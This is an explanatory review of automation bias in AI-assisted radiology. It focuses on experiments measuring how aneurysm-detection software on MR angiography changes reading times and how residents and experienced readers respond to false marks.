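# Automation bias in radiology: how AI assistance changes reading times and the response to false findings at different levels of experience

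## How radiologists read with AI, and how the effects are measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output when one's own reading of the evidence would have been better. In radiology, the system is software trained on large collections of past scans to recognise signs of disease, and its user is the radiologist, the physician who interprets the scan and signs the report. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) write in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement of radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, that most of this software helps to find or measure abnormalities or supports a diagnostic decision. Some newer programs also help to write the report. A good program is right far more often than it is wrong, so following it is usually the better choice. Problems arise when it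 is wrong, and it is difficult to find out how radiologists respond in those cases.

### An ordinary reading, and where the software comes in

Time-of-flight magnetic resonance angiography (TOF-MRA) is an MRI method that shows blood vessels without injected contrast. A radiologist checking a TOF-MRA scan of the head for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall that can burst, first searches the scan by scrolling through the slices and following each artery. The radiologist then inspects anything that stands out, checking whether a bulge is still there from another angle, whether a small branch leaves from its tip, and whether it was on last year's scan. Next, the radiologist decides whether the finding is an aneurysm, a normal variant or something in between, and may recommend doing nothing, repeating the scan in a year or referring the patient to a specialist. Reading a mammogram, an X-ray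 image of the breast, involves the same steps. The decision is usually a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading breast images by suspicion of cancer, and in screening the recommendation is whether to call the woman back.

Radiologists make mistakes at all of these steps even without AI. Conti (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, puts the error rate of practising radiologists at 3% to 6%. In one experiment that Conti recounts, 24 radiologists looked for lung nodules on CT scans, and about 83% of them overlooked a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, that the experimenters had inserted into the last scan. Radiologists can also find a lesion and then misjudge it. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* describes a radiologist who measured two liver tumours through nine examinations in order of date and concluded that the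 disease was stable, although a direct comparison of the second with the eighth showed clear progression. Each measurement had anchored the next. An AI result is another early piece of information that can act as an anchor.

AI output can enter a radiologist's reading at any step. A mark, typically a circle or a coloured overlay, affects the search by drawing the eye to one spot. A score affects the judgment that follows. Transpara, a commercial program for mammograms, for example, rates each examination from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer and also marks suspicious regions. A suggested category, such as a BI-RADS grade, directly affects the decision. A drafted report covers findings, decision and recommendation together, and the radiologist then checks them. Some output arrives before the image is open. In a German screening study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection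 in population-based mammography screening*, the worklist showed which examinations the program had tagged as normal, and some radiologists chose their viewing software based on those tags.

A radiologist can easily read too much into the absence of a mark, which gives information only about the abnormalities that the program looks for. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which advises makers of detection software on how to test it, therefore lists the reader's knowledge of what the program is designed to mark among the factors that affect performance. Other factors it lists are the size, shape and number of the marks and when they appear.

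### AI first, AI second, or both at once

In AI-first reading, the radiologist sees the AI result before forming an opinion. In AI-second reading, the radiologist reads the scan alone, then sees the result and can revise. Simultaneous display, also called concurrent reading, shows the image and the result together. Because a bright mark is hard to ignore, simultaneous display probably works much like AI-first reading for many radiologists. Hospitals can also use the software for triage, to sort cases before anyone reads them.

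*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared simultaneous display with AI-second reading. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each read 40 X-ray images of dogs and judged which of 33 findings were present in each image. One group saw the program's answers together with the image, while the other had to record provisional answers first. The second group agreed less with the program's answers, whether right or wrong, and rarely changed a provisional answer that differed from the program's. Although the program was more accurate than the participants, the closer agreement under simultaneous display improved their accuracy only marginally, because they also adopted its errors. The program's answers had minimal influence on judgments about life-threatening findings.

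In the dog experiment, recording a provisional answer did not lengthen the reading, which surprised the researchers. Conti, however, describes AI-second reading as slower, with better sensitivity but possibly more false alarms, and simultaneous display as faster. Both may be true, because participants in the dog experiment had to answer 33 questions per image, which could easily have masked the extra time needed for a second look. The experiment was also small, and the team had deliberately favoured images on which experts disagreed, where any advice can have more influence.

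### Commission errors, omission errors and neglect

A false-positive AI result is a mark or grade that reports disease where there is none. A radiologist who acts on it makes a commission error. On TOF-MRA, the software may mark an infundibulum, a harmless funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off, and the radiologist may then report it as an aneurysm. The Munich experiment *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included such a false mark. A false-negative AI result is the absence of a mark, or a reassuring grade, where disease is present. A radiologist who misses the disease for that reason makes an omission error. Conti describes how, in a busy screening session, a radiologist could sign off an unmarked mammogram as negative without a close look and leave a small mass with spiky edges unreported.

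The terms come from research on cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned the aided students that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event 6 times and gave a wrong instruction 6 times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, even though the gauges contradicted them. Professionals did no better in a related test described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Virtually all the pilots in a flight simulation shut down an engine after a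 false fire message, though they said afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

Skitka's students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time. They followed it despite underestimating its accuracy, so blind faith does not explain these results very well. They also did better overall with the aid, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 without it. Automation bias can exist alongside a net benefit, and in medicine it often seems to. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note that most research finds better overall performance with decision support, and that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

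The opposite error is to neglect good advice. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse", and they name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Psychologists also describe algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon a program after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms human judgment. A large experiment with chest X-rays found that radiologists, too, sometimes neglect good advice. Studies of AI assistance therefore have to allow for both over-reliance and neglect.

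### Why most positive results can be false

Three ratios describe how good a test is, whether the test is software, a radiologist alone or the two together. Suppose a program examines 1,000 people, 20 of whom have the disease. The counts below are invented.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI result positive | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| AI result negative | 2 | 882 | 884 |
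| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the program marks as diseased, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it marks as disease-free, here 882 of 980, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are true. In this example it is only 18 of 116, or about 16%, so more than four in five positive results are false even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

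The cause is the number of healthy people. An error rate of 10% among 980 of them yields far more positives than a success rate of 90% among 20 patients. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of people who have the disease. If prevalence falls from 2% to 0.5% and the program stays the same, the value drops to about 4%. If half of the people have the disease, it rises to 90%.

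Radiologists therefore encounter far more false-positive AI results than false-negative ones. A reader who sees false positives every day has reason to discount the next mark, which is how disuse begins. Parasuraman and Riley attribute many false alarms to designers who ignored how rare the condition was. In the table, only 2 of the 884 people with a negative result have the disease, so a radiologist who carefully re-examines all of those scans will almost always find nothing, and skipping that effort will seldom lead to a missed case.

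### How a reader study isolates the effect of a wrong result

When a radiologist and the software both miss a cancer, the cause may be automation bias, or the cancer may simply have been hard to see. Researchers separate these explanations with a reader study, in which several radiologists read the same cases under different conditions, here with and without AI. Suppose that radiologists reading alone call 20% of a set of healthy scans diseased, and that they call 50% of the same scans diseased when the software has falsely marked them. The false marks then account for 30 percentage points. With only the aided readings, researchers would have attributed all 50 to the software. This comparison is possible in imaging because radiologists can make the same error without AI, for example by mistaking a normal vessel for disease. Skitka had no comparison group for commission errors in her cockpit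 research, because participants without the automation had no wrong instruction to follow.

Researchers also need a reference standard, such as a biopsy, later scans or an expert panel's verdict, to know which calls are wrong. Screening programmes learn of some misses through interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening examination and the next scheduled one.

Studies commonly use two designs. For software that shows its output during the reading, the FDA describes a crossover design, in which each radiologist reads half of the cases with AI and half without in the first session, then swaps the halves in the second. The agency recommends a washout period of at least four weeks between sessions to help readers forget the cases. For software meant as a second reader, the radiologist can read each case alone and then immediately again with the AI result. This sequential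 design reduces chance variation between sessions, but the aided reading also benefits from extra time, and a radiologist who knows that help is coming may be less thorough in the first pass. The design is also of little use for showing that AI saves reading time, the time from opening a case to recording a decision, because the aided reading always follows an unaided one and adds to the total time.

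The program in the table misses 2 patients in 1,000, so a researcher would need about 15,000 ordinary scans to collect 30 misses. Reader studies therefore use an enriched test set, which contains far more disease, or far more AI errors, than ordinary practice. Researchers either select cases on which the software really failed or plant errors by altering its output. Selected errors are realistic, though they tend to fall on difficult images. Researchers can plant errors on any image, but these may look implausible. The FDA accepts enrichment with diseased cases and even with difficult ones, but it advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. That advice suits a manufacturer who wants to show that a product improves reading. An experiment on automation bias needs cases on which the software failed, because it measures how readers respond to those failures.

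Such an experiment can show which way a wrong AI result moves readers and how susceptible they are under test conditions. It cannot show how often this happens in a hospital, because that depends on how often the software errs there. If a false mark raised the chance of a wrong call by 30 percentage points, software that made 98 false marks per 1,000 people would cause about 29 additional wrong calls, and software that made a tenth as many would cause about 3. The 30 points may also not carry over to practice. Readers in an experiment know that no patient depends on their answer, and if they notice that disease is common in the test set, they may change their threshold for calling a scan abnormal, which the FDA calls context bias. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the same concern about clinical practice, where triage software can concentrate cancers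 in a reading list and shift the radiologist's threshold without the radiologist noticing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes simulated reading experiments as sources of hypotheses and concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI does not yet establish how large or lasting the effects are.

Comparisons between novices and experts are also uncertain because "experience" may mean years in practice, board certification or specialisation in one part of the body. A general radiologist with twenty years in practice may have read fewer brain angiograms than a neuroradiologist with five. Some studies group readers by training grade. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, residents, who are still in specialist training, tended to give higher likelihood scores for cancer with AI, although the overall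 categories they assigned did not change significantly. Readers also differ in their familiarity with AI. Of the 24 veterinary radiologists whom Fogliato and colleagues first selected, half had labelled images for machine learning and the rest had never worked with an AI tool. With only a handful of readers in each group, often from a single hospital, it is hard to tell which of these differences explains a gap between "experienced" and "inexperienced" readers.

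## False aneurysm findings and reading times in the Munich experiment

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine readers at three levels of experience to look for aneurysms on the same 20 scans, once with AI and once without. All three groups read faster with AI. When the software marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm, the least experienced readers became clearly more suspicious of that vessel, while the most experienced on average did not. The experiment was small, and the evidence that AI shortened reading times is stronger than the evidence that experience protects against false marks.

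### Aneurysms and the vessels that resemble them

Most brain aneurysms are saccular, which means they are small sacs that bulge from one side of an artery, often where it divides. A fusiform aneurysm is a widening of the whole vessel. Kim and colleagues assume that about 2% of people have an aneurysm, and most never notice it. If it bursts, it causes a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a form of stroke in which blood spreads around the brain. *Detection of cerebral aneurysms using artificial intelligence* (Din, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) reports that this kills up to 44% of patients. Bursting is rare. *Clinical Comparison of Two Versions of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence System* (Kuwabara, Ikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives a yearly risk of about 0.95% in Japan, where the risk is about 2.8 times as high as in Western populations.

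A doctor who finds a small aneurysm therefore often recommends a follow-up MRI scan instead of immediate treatment. If MRI is inconclusive, the next step can be digital subtraction angiography (DSA), in which a doctor threads a catheter into the arteries and injects contrast while taking X-rays. DSA shows the vessels more reliably than MRI, but it is invasive and can cause complications.

Several normal vessels can look like a small sac on TOF-MRA. Kim and colleagues classified five of the false marks as vascular loops, three as infundibula and two as perforators. A vascular loop is a tight bend in an artery, and a slice through the bend can show a round spot beside the vessel. An infundibulum is funnel-shaped and, unlike an aneurysm, has a small branch continuing from its tip. *Features of “false positive” unruptured intracranial aneurysms on screening magnetic resonance angiography*, a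 study of suspected aneurysms that DSA ruled out, uses a visible branch to tell the two apart. A perforator is a tiny artery that runs from a large one into the brain tissue, and its first millimetre or two can look like a bump.

The software also marked a fenestration, which *Internal carotid artery-middle cerebral artery junction small arterial ring* defines as a single artery that divides into two channels and then fuses again. That makes eleven false marks, although Kim and colleagues' breakdown adds up to ten. The false marks measured 1.2 to 2.9 mm across, and the real aneurysms measured 2.5 to 5.6 mm. Size was a useful clue in this set, since a reader who rejected every mark below 2.5 mm would have dismissed eight of the eleven false ones and no real aneurysms.

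### How the experiment worked

The scans came from an outpatient practice in Munich that routinely uses mdbrain, a commercial program that marks suspected aneurysms on TOF-MRA. The researchers found suitable cases by searching the text of radiologists' reports in the radiology information system. This search probably favoured false marks that a radiologist thought worth mentioning, and therefore the more convincing ones.

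Ten scans showed no aneurysm but had a false mark. The other ten contained twelve aneurysms, all marked by the software. Kim and colleagues describe these ten scans as free of false marks, but they also list an infundibulum in one of them. The reference standard was the verdict of two senior neuroradiologists, with 16 and 9 years of experience in the field, who reviewed every scan independently and agreed on all 20. A DSA examination was available for only one patient.

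The three inexperienced readers were residents with 6 to 12 months in neuroradiology. The moderately experienced readers were board-certified radiologists with 2 to 3 years in neuroradiology, and the very experienced readers were board-certified neuroradiologists with 4, 6 and 14 years of experience.

In a crossover design, each reader read the 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without, so practice affected both conditions about equally. The two sessions were at least four weeks apart, and 45 days on average. For the readings with AI, the researchers told readers to examine the marks before the original images (AI-first reading). To build trust in the software, they showed the readers five other scans with correct marks before the first session. The readers did not know how the study worked or how many marks would be false.

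The readers rated each segment of the anterior circulation, the arteries that supply the front and middle of the brain, as 1 if an aneurysm was certainly absent, 2 if likely absent, 3 if likely present and 4 if certainly present. For each suspected aneurysm, they also recommended one of three options: no follow-up, an MRI scan or DSA. A time-tracking program recorded how long they took. To measure the effect of a false mark, Kim and colleagues compared each reader's rating of the marked segment with the same reader's rating when the mark was hidden.

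The five correct examples and the AI-first instruction encouraged readers to trust the marks, but the many false marks could undermine that trust. In a 2024 preprint, the researchers warned that readers who saw dubious marks early might have trusted later ones less, so the experiment might underestimate automation bias. The published version omits this warning, but it still seems reasonable.

### Suspicion, follow-up and accuracy in each group

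Each cell in the table gives the result without AI, then with AI. The first three rows cover only the false findings. Each group has 30 ratings, from three readers and ten findings, so this analysis omits one of the eleven false marks.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "certainly absent", out of 30 | 19 → 7 | 18 → 14 | 19 → 19 |
| Follow-up MRI recommended, out of 30 | 9 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
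| DSA recommended, out of 30 | 1 → 1 | 4 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Mean reading time, in seconds | 228.2 → 164.1 | 156.5 → 126.2 | 153.5 → 117.9 |
| Time saved | 28% | 19% | 23% |
| Sensitivity, per aneurysm | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.97 |
| Specificity, per patient | 0.81 → 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.88 → 0.94 |

Without AI, each group rated an aneurysm as less than certainly absent in 11 or 12 of the 30 vessels that the software had falsely marked, so even neuroradiologists found some of them suspicious. With the marks visible, this number rose to 23 among the residents and 16 among the board-certified radiologists but stayed at 11 among the neuroradiologists. A test across the full range of the neuroradiologists' ratings also found no significant shift (p = 0.59).

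The false marks raised the ratings significantly across all nine readers (p = 0.01). The increase was significant among the residents (p = 0.002) but not among the board-certified radiologists (p = 0.18). Most of the increases were for vessels that the same reader had called certainly healthy without AI, so the marks mainly created new doubts.

A resident who raises a rating from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" still considers the vessel healthy, and Kim and colleagues counted only ratings of 3 and 4 as a diagnosis of aneurysm. But a resident with only slight doubt may still recommend another scan. With AI, the residents recommended follow-up for 22 of the 30 false findings, compared with 10 without it (p = 0.005). These numbers almost match the 23 and 11 findings about which they had any doubt. The entire increase was in MRI recommendations, while DSA recommendations stayed at one.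 The extra scans would cost money and worry patients but would not expose them to the risks of a catheter.

The residents also benefited most from the software. Their sensitivity of 0.69 without AI corresponds to 25 correct calls out of 36 (twelve aneurysms, each read by three residents), and with AI they found all 36. This gain is statistically significant (p = 0.001), whereas the fall in their specificity from 0.81 to 0.66 could be due to chance (p = 0.20). The software therefore had a mixed effect on inexperienced readers, who missed fewer aneurysms but ordered more unnecessary scans. The readers in the study overwhelmingly considered a missed aneurysm the more serious mistake.

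However, the test set made a large gain in sensitivity easy to achieve because the software had marked every aneurysm. A reader who accepted all the marks without looking at the images would also have reached a sensitivity of 1.00. The residents did not do that, or their specificity would have fallen much further, but in practice their sensitivity would be lower whenever they relied on software that had overlooked an aneurysm.

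Specificity did not rise steadily with experience. Without AI, the board-certified radiologists had the lowest specificity of the three groups, at 0.70. They also found nearly all the aneurysms, so they may have been more willing than the residents to call a doubtful vessel abnormal. With AI, their specificity rose to 0.79 and the neuroradiologists' rose from 0.88 to 0.94, but neither change was significant.

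### How often a mark is right in practice

Kim and colleagues estimate how often a positive AI result would be true for software with a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%, in a population where 2% have an aneurysm. Among 10,000 people, 200 would then have an aneurysm and 9,800 would not:

- true positives: 0.912 × 200 ≈ 182
- false positives: (1 − 0.835) × 9,800 = 1,617
- positive predictive value: 182 ÷ (182 + 1,617) ≈ 10.1%

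Kim and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 11.3% and conclude that only one in nine AI findings is a true aneurysm. In their simulation of 10,000 cases, the source of the counts above, they print 11.3% beside the fraction 182/1,799, which equals 10.1%. The printed figure matches 182 ÷ 1,617, the ratio of true to false positives. About one positive result in ten would therefore be real. The error is small and does not undermine their argument.

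The inputs are a bigger source of uncertainty. Both accuracy figures come from Din and colleagues, who pooled six studies of software working without a radiologist. Their review covers CT, MRI and DSA, and they judged most of the studies at high risk of bias. The 95% confidence intervals are 82.2% to 95.8% for sensitivity and 72.9% to 90.6% for specificity. At a prevalence of 2%, the least favourable ends of these intervals give a positive predictive value of about 6% and the most favourable ends about 17%. Prevalence matters just as much. With the original accuracy figures, the positive predictive value is about 15% at the 3.2% prevalence that Din and colleagues cite for the general population, and 26% at 6%, the upper end of the range in Kuwabara and colleagues.

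*Worthwhile or Not?* (Mueller, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), a study at another Munich university hospital, tested the same product, mdbrain, on 1,761 routine head scans from patients with no previously known aneurysm. The software marked at least one finding in 387 scans (22%). Specialists reviewed its 496 marks and considered 37 (7.5%) to be certain aneurysms. Including findings they called likely or unlikely aneurysms raises the share to 25.2%. The calculation above is per patient rather than per mark, but the 37 certain aneurysms can account for at most 37 of the 387 marked scans, or just under 10%, which is close to the calculated value.

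Many of the false marks in routine scans were probably easier to dismiss than those in the experiment. In the general radiology department's 854 scans, 111 of 314 marks did not lie on an artery. The same was true of 40 of the 182 marks in *Evaluation of AI-Powered Routine Screening of Clinically Acquired cMRIs* (2025), the pilot study by Schmidt and colleagues that supplied the other 907 scans. The false marks shown to Kim and colleagues' readers were all on real vessels that resembled aneurysms.

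Newer software still produces many false marks. Kuwabara and colleagues compared two versions of a Japanese program, EIRL aneurysm, on 404 scans from seven institutions. The update reduced false marks from 1.16 to 0.88 per scan, while sensitivity stayed at about 94%. For a screening population in which 3% have an aneurysm, they project 955 false marks per 1,000 examinations with the new version. They define false marks broadly, including those on infundibula and on aneurysms smaller than 2 mm. The reviewing neurosurgeons considered about half of the new version's marks on normal anatomy worth a radiologist's attention. Several researchers work for the manufacturer.

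In the Munich experiment, the residents recommended MRI for 12 more of the 30 false findings with AI than without, an increase of 40 percentage points. If residents read all 10,000 scans in the calculation and responded the same way to the 1,617 false-positive results, they would recommend about 650 additional MRI scans. The number in a hospital would probably be lower, since many routine marks are less convincing and a senior radiologist usually checks a resident's report. The residents also had less reason to discount a mark in the experiment than in daily work, because 12 of the software's 23 marks were correct.

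Mueller and colleagues found that radiologists had left 124 of the 137 suspicious findings out of their original reports. They estimated that with AI as a second reader, one in 24 patients would need further imaging because of a finding absent from the original report, and that reviewing 221 scans would uncover one additional probable aneurysm for which doctors might consider treatment. The specialists who made these recommendations read the scans only with the AI results, so the study cannot separate automation bias from sound clinical judgment.

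### What happened to reading times

Mean reading time fell by 24%, from 179.4 seconds without AI to 136.0 seconds with it. The residents saved the most time, 64 seconds per scan, but still took longer with AI than the neuroradiologists did without it. Kim and colleagues found the saving noteworthy because half of the cases contained false marks, which researchers had suspected of adding to the workload. In an earlier experiment with the same software, some readers became faster and others slower (*Impact of an AI software on the diagnostic performance and reading time*).

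The neuroradiologists became 23% faster with no measured rise in suspicion at the false marks, while the residents became 28% faster and much more suspicious at those marks. Because the time savings were similar, average reading times alone would not have shown how differently the two groups responded to the software's errors.

Kim and colleagues report reading times by group but do not separate scans with correct marks from scans with false ones. The published averages are compatible with readers saving a great deal of time on real aneurysms, where the mark pointed straight to the finding, and losing some of it while ruling out a vascular loop. They are also compatible with readers quickly accepting false marks. Distinguishing these patterns would require each reader's time on scans with false marks, with and without AI, and the rating that the reader gave.

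The design also could not show whether faster reading with AI leads radiologists to miss unmarked aneurysms. Every aneurysm in the set had a mark, so a reader could have skipped the unmarked vessels and still found all twelve. Every scan read with AI also had at least one mark, whereas 78% of the scans in Mueller and colleagues' study had none. The experiment therefore did not measure how quickly or carefully radiologists read scans without marks, which make up most of their work.

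The number of seconds saved may also differ in routine practice. Kim and colleagues suspect that their readers looked more thoroughly than usual because they had explicit instructions to search for aneurysms. The task was also narrower than routine reporting of a head MRI, which includes examining the brain tissue and the remaining arteries. The 43 seconds saved are a quarter of the time for an aneurysm search but would be a smaller part of a complete reading.

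### How firmly the results separate the groups

The main weakness of the comparison by experience is that each group had only three readers. Kim and colleagues analysed the 30 pairs of ratings in a group with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes between paired values and checks whether they tend to go in one direction. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but each reader contributed ten of them and each vessel three. If one resident is unusually trusting, or one vascular loop is unusually easy to mistake for an aneurysm, several ratings shift together. The p values are therefore probably too small, including the 0.002 for the residents.

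The researchers also tested each group separately and never tested whether the groups differed. A significant result for the residents and a non-significant one for the neuroradiologists do not by themselves establish a difference between the two. For example, the board-certified radiologists rated 14 false findings as certainly absent with AI and 18 without it. This result is compatible with no effect or with a moderate one that a larger experiment would have detected.

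A fair comparison would treat each reader as one observation. Even if every resident's suspicion rose more than every neuroradiologist's, the two-sided p value would be 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This is the smallest value possible, because there are 20 ways to divide six readers into two groups of three, and two of them produce such a complete separation, one in each direction. A test for a trend across all nine readers could give a lower p value. Kim and colleagues calculated correlations across the nine and found that readers with more neuroradiology experience were more accurate, faster and less often unsure. They did not report a correlation between experience and the change in ratings at false marks, which would bear directly on automation bias.

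The sample-size calculation seems to make the experiment look larger than it was. Kim and colleagues calculated a minimum of 208 and compared it with their 360 readings. For a paired test with the small effect they assumed, 0.2 standard deviations, the usual formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 196 pairs, and the Wilcoxon test needs slightly more, so the 208 appears to refer to pairs. The experiment had 180 pairs, of which 90 concerned false findings, 30 in each group. The same formula suggests that with 30 pairs the researchers could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more. They could easily have missed a modest automation bias among the neuroradiologists.

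The evidence on reading times is stronger. Each group contributed 60 pairs, all three groups became faster, and the differences were large compared with what chance would usually produce. The readings are no more independent than the ratings, but a few unusual readers are less likely to have produced the same pattern in three separate groups.

The reference standard may also contain errors. In the study of aneurysms that DSA refuted, 29 of 46 false suspicions lay on the last segment of the internal carotid artery, where a harmless widening is hard to tell from an aneurysm on MRA. Only one Munich patient had DSA, so the two experts could have misjudged a small finding. Kim and colleagues point out that their most senior reader, with 14 years in neuroradiology, agreed with the two experts on every case without AI. This supports the standard, although three experts can misread the same ambiguous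 image. It also means that the other two neuroradiologists made all the errors their group made without AI. An error in the standard would affect sensitivity and specificity more than the main finding on suspicion, because the residents' ratings of those vessels rose when the marks were visible, whether or not the vessels had aneurysms.

### The readers' remarks on follow-up and complacency

The readers gave the software a median rating of 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the inexperienced readers in particular found it reassuring. Several comments, however, suggest that the readers' ratings and recommendations in the experiment may differ from those they would make at work.

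Two radiologists said they would feel bound to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. Some of the more experienced readers said they might do this in practice. One reader added that an AI finding also unsettles the doctor who ordered the scan, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. The readers faced no such pressure in the experiment. The neuroradiologists' recommendations for follow-up MRI at false marks, which fell from 8 to 6, may therefore reflect how they read the image more than how many scans they would order in a hospital.

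Readers also warned that the software encourages complacency and that radiologists should deliberately check every arterial segment. Yet many assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook. These attitudes could lead to omission errors, but Kim and colleagues could not test for them because the set contained no false-negative AI results. They acknowledge this limit and cite sensitivities from 67% to 100% for aneurysm software in earlier research.

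The evidence on mdbrain is mixed. *Evaluation of AI-Powered Routine Screening of Clinically Acquired cMRIs* reports that an earlier evaluation of an older version found a sensitivity of only 72.6%. In the larger study by Mueller and colleagues, a newer version detected 37 of 38 definite aneurysms. But the specialists in that study reviewed every scan the software had marked and only a random sample of the rest, so they would usually not have found an aneurysm that both the software and the original radiologist had missed.

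## Reading times in two other aneurysm studies, in Bonn and Lausanne

In the Munich experiment, all three groups of readers saved time with AI. Two other experiments on TOF-MRA also timed readers with and without AI, but not every reader saved time. At University Hospital Bonn, two of six readers slowed down with mdbrain, the software used in Munich. At Lausanne University Hospital, both readers slowed down with a program that the hospital's own researchers had built. Unlike the Munich test set, the Bonn and Lausanne sets contained aneurysms that the AI had not marked, so these experiments also provide some evidence on omission errors.

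### Six readers in Bonn

For *Impact of an AI software on the diagnostic performance and reading time*, the Bonn researchers recruited three medical students who had never interpreted scans, a resident with 2 years in neuroradiology, a radiologist with 6 years of experience and a neuroradiologist with 12. Each searched 186 scans for aneurysms, first with the AI results beside the images and then, at least six weeks later, without them. Forty-four of the patients had a total of 54 aneurysms. The software marked 37 of these and made 25 false marks, about one for every seven scans.

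Each cell in the table gives the result without AI, then with AI. The researchers counted a patient with aneurysms as a success only if the reader found all of them and reported no false ones.

| Reader | Mean reading time, in seconds | Sensitivity, per patient | Specificity, per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologist | 79 → 73 | 72.7% → 81.8% | 89.4% → 93.7% |
| Radiologist | 55 → 64 | 75.0% → 79.5% | 98.6% → 96.5% |
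| Resident | 72 → 63 | 52.3% → 63.4% | 91.2% → 95.1% |
| Student A | 295 → 399 | 70.5% → 70.5% | 94.6% → 96.8% |
| Student B | 222 → 92 | 68.2% → 65.6% | 92.3% → 97.2% |
| Student C | 173 → 123 | 59.1% → 65.9% | 93.4% → 94.4% |
| All six | 149 → 136 | 66.3% → 71.2% | 93.3% → 95.4% |

The mean saving of 13 seconds depends on student B. The mean for the other five readers rises from about 135 to 144 seconds with AI, mostly because of student A. For the three doctors alone, it hardly changes, from 69 to 67 seconds. The Bonn average therefore gives little indication of how much time a hospital would save.

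The order of the sessions adds to the uncertainty, because every reader used AI in the first one. Any practice effect would have shortened the unaided readings and made reading with AI look slower by comparison. The Bonn researchers chose this order because Sohn and colleagues had used the reverse in an earlier study, which could have favoured the AI. They attribute student A's longer time with AI to practice, and a beginner could well speed up after 186 scans. However, students B and C had the same practice and took longer in the second session. Practice is also a weak explanation for the radiologist, who already had six years of experience. The difference between sessions was statistically significant for each of the six readers, but this does not establish its cause.

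Student B's times suggest that the student read differently with AI. This student's quickest unaided reading took 123 seconds, longer than the average reading with AI. The student may have gone straight to the marks and spent less time following the unmarked arteries. In that case, the number of aneurysms found would depend heavily on the software, which marked 37 of the 54. With AI, the resident and the three students each found between 36 and 38. The radiologist found 43 and the neuroradiologist 47, so the neuroradiologist must have found at least ten that had no mark.

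The match between the less experienced readers and the software may be a coincidence, since the totals do not show whether they found the same aneurysms. These readers also did not simply accept the software's marks. Student B reported seven false aneurysms in the whole set, or about 0.04 per scan, compared with the software's 25 false marks.

Totals can also hide omission errors. In an invented example, a student working alone finds 27 aneurysms that the AI marks and 5 that it doesn't, and with AI finds 35 marked and 2 unmarked. The total rises from 32 to 37, although the student now misses three aneurysms they found without help. To detect this, researchers would have to report sensitivity separately for marked and unmarked aneurysms.

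As a group, the Bonn readers were more accurate with AI. The number of false aneurysms they reported fell from 0.09 to 0.06 per scan (p = 0.005), and their sensitivity per patient rose from 66.7% to 75.0% (p = 0.04), though no individual reader's accuracy changed significantly. The researchers suggest that the software made so few false marks that the absence of a mark reassured readers who were unsure about a vessel. In one of their examples, the neuroradiologist reported an infundibulum as an aneurysm without AI but correctly dismissed it when the software left it unmarked. The software also left 17 aneurysms unmarked, and the same reassurance at any of these would have produced an omission error.

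### Two readers in Lausanne

*Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025) tested two radiologists, with 2 and 13 years of experience in neuroimaging, on 100 scans. The scans came from 37 patients with a total of 47 aneurysms and 63 people with none. The study used a crossover design with about 40 days between sessions, so practice cannot easily explain a difference in reading times.

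The program marked 35 of the 47 aneurysms (74%), but it also averaged 1.62 false marks per scan, so fewer than one mark in five was correct. It displayed the marks on a separate copy of the scan, as red outlines with a probability beside each. The researchers had not calibrated these probabilities, so a mark labelled 37% did not necessarily have a 37% chance of being real. In one patient, a real aneurysm was labelled 37% and a false mark was labelled 22%. The readers could open the marked or unmarked scan first and could ignore the marks.

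The junior radiologist's median reading time rose from 107 seconds without AI to 122 with it, and the senior's rose from 89 to 103. Both increases are around 15% and too large to attribute to chance. Di Noto timed the readings himself with a stopwatch, from when the images were open until the reader closed the case. He had helped to build the program and might have favoured it, which makes the longer times with AI more credible.

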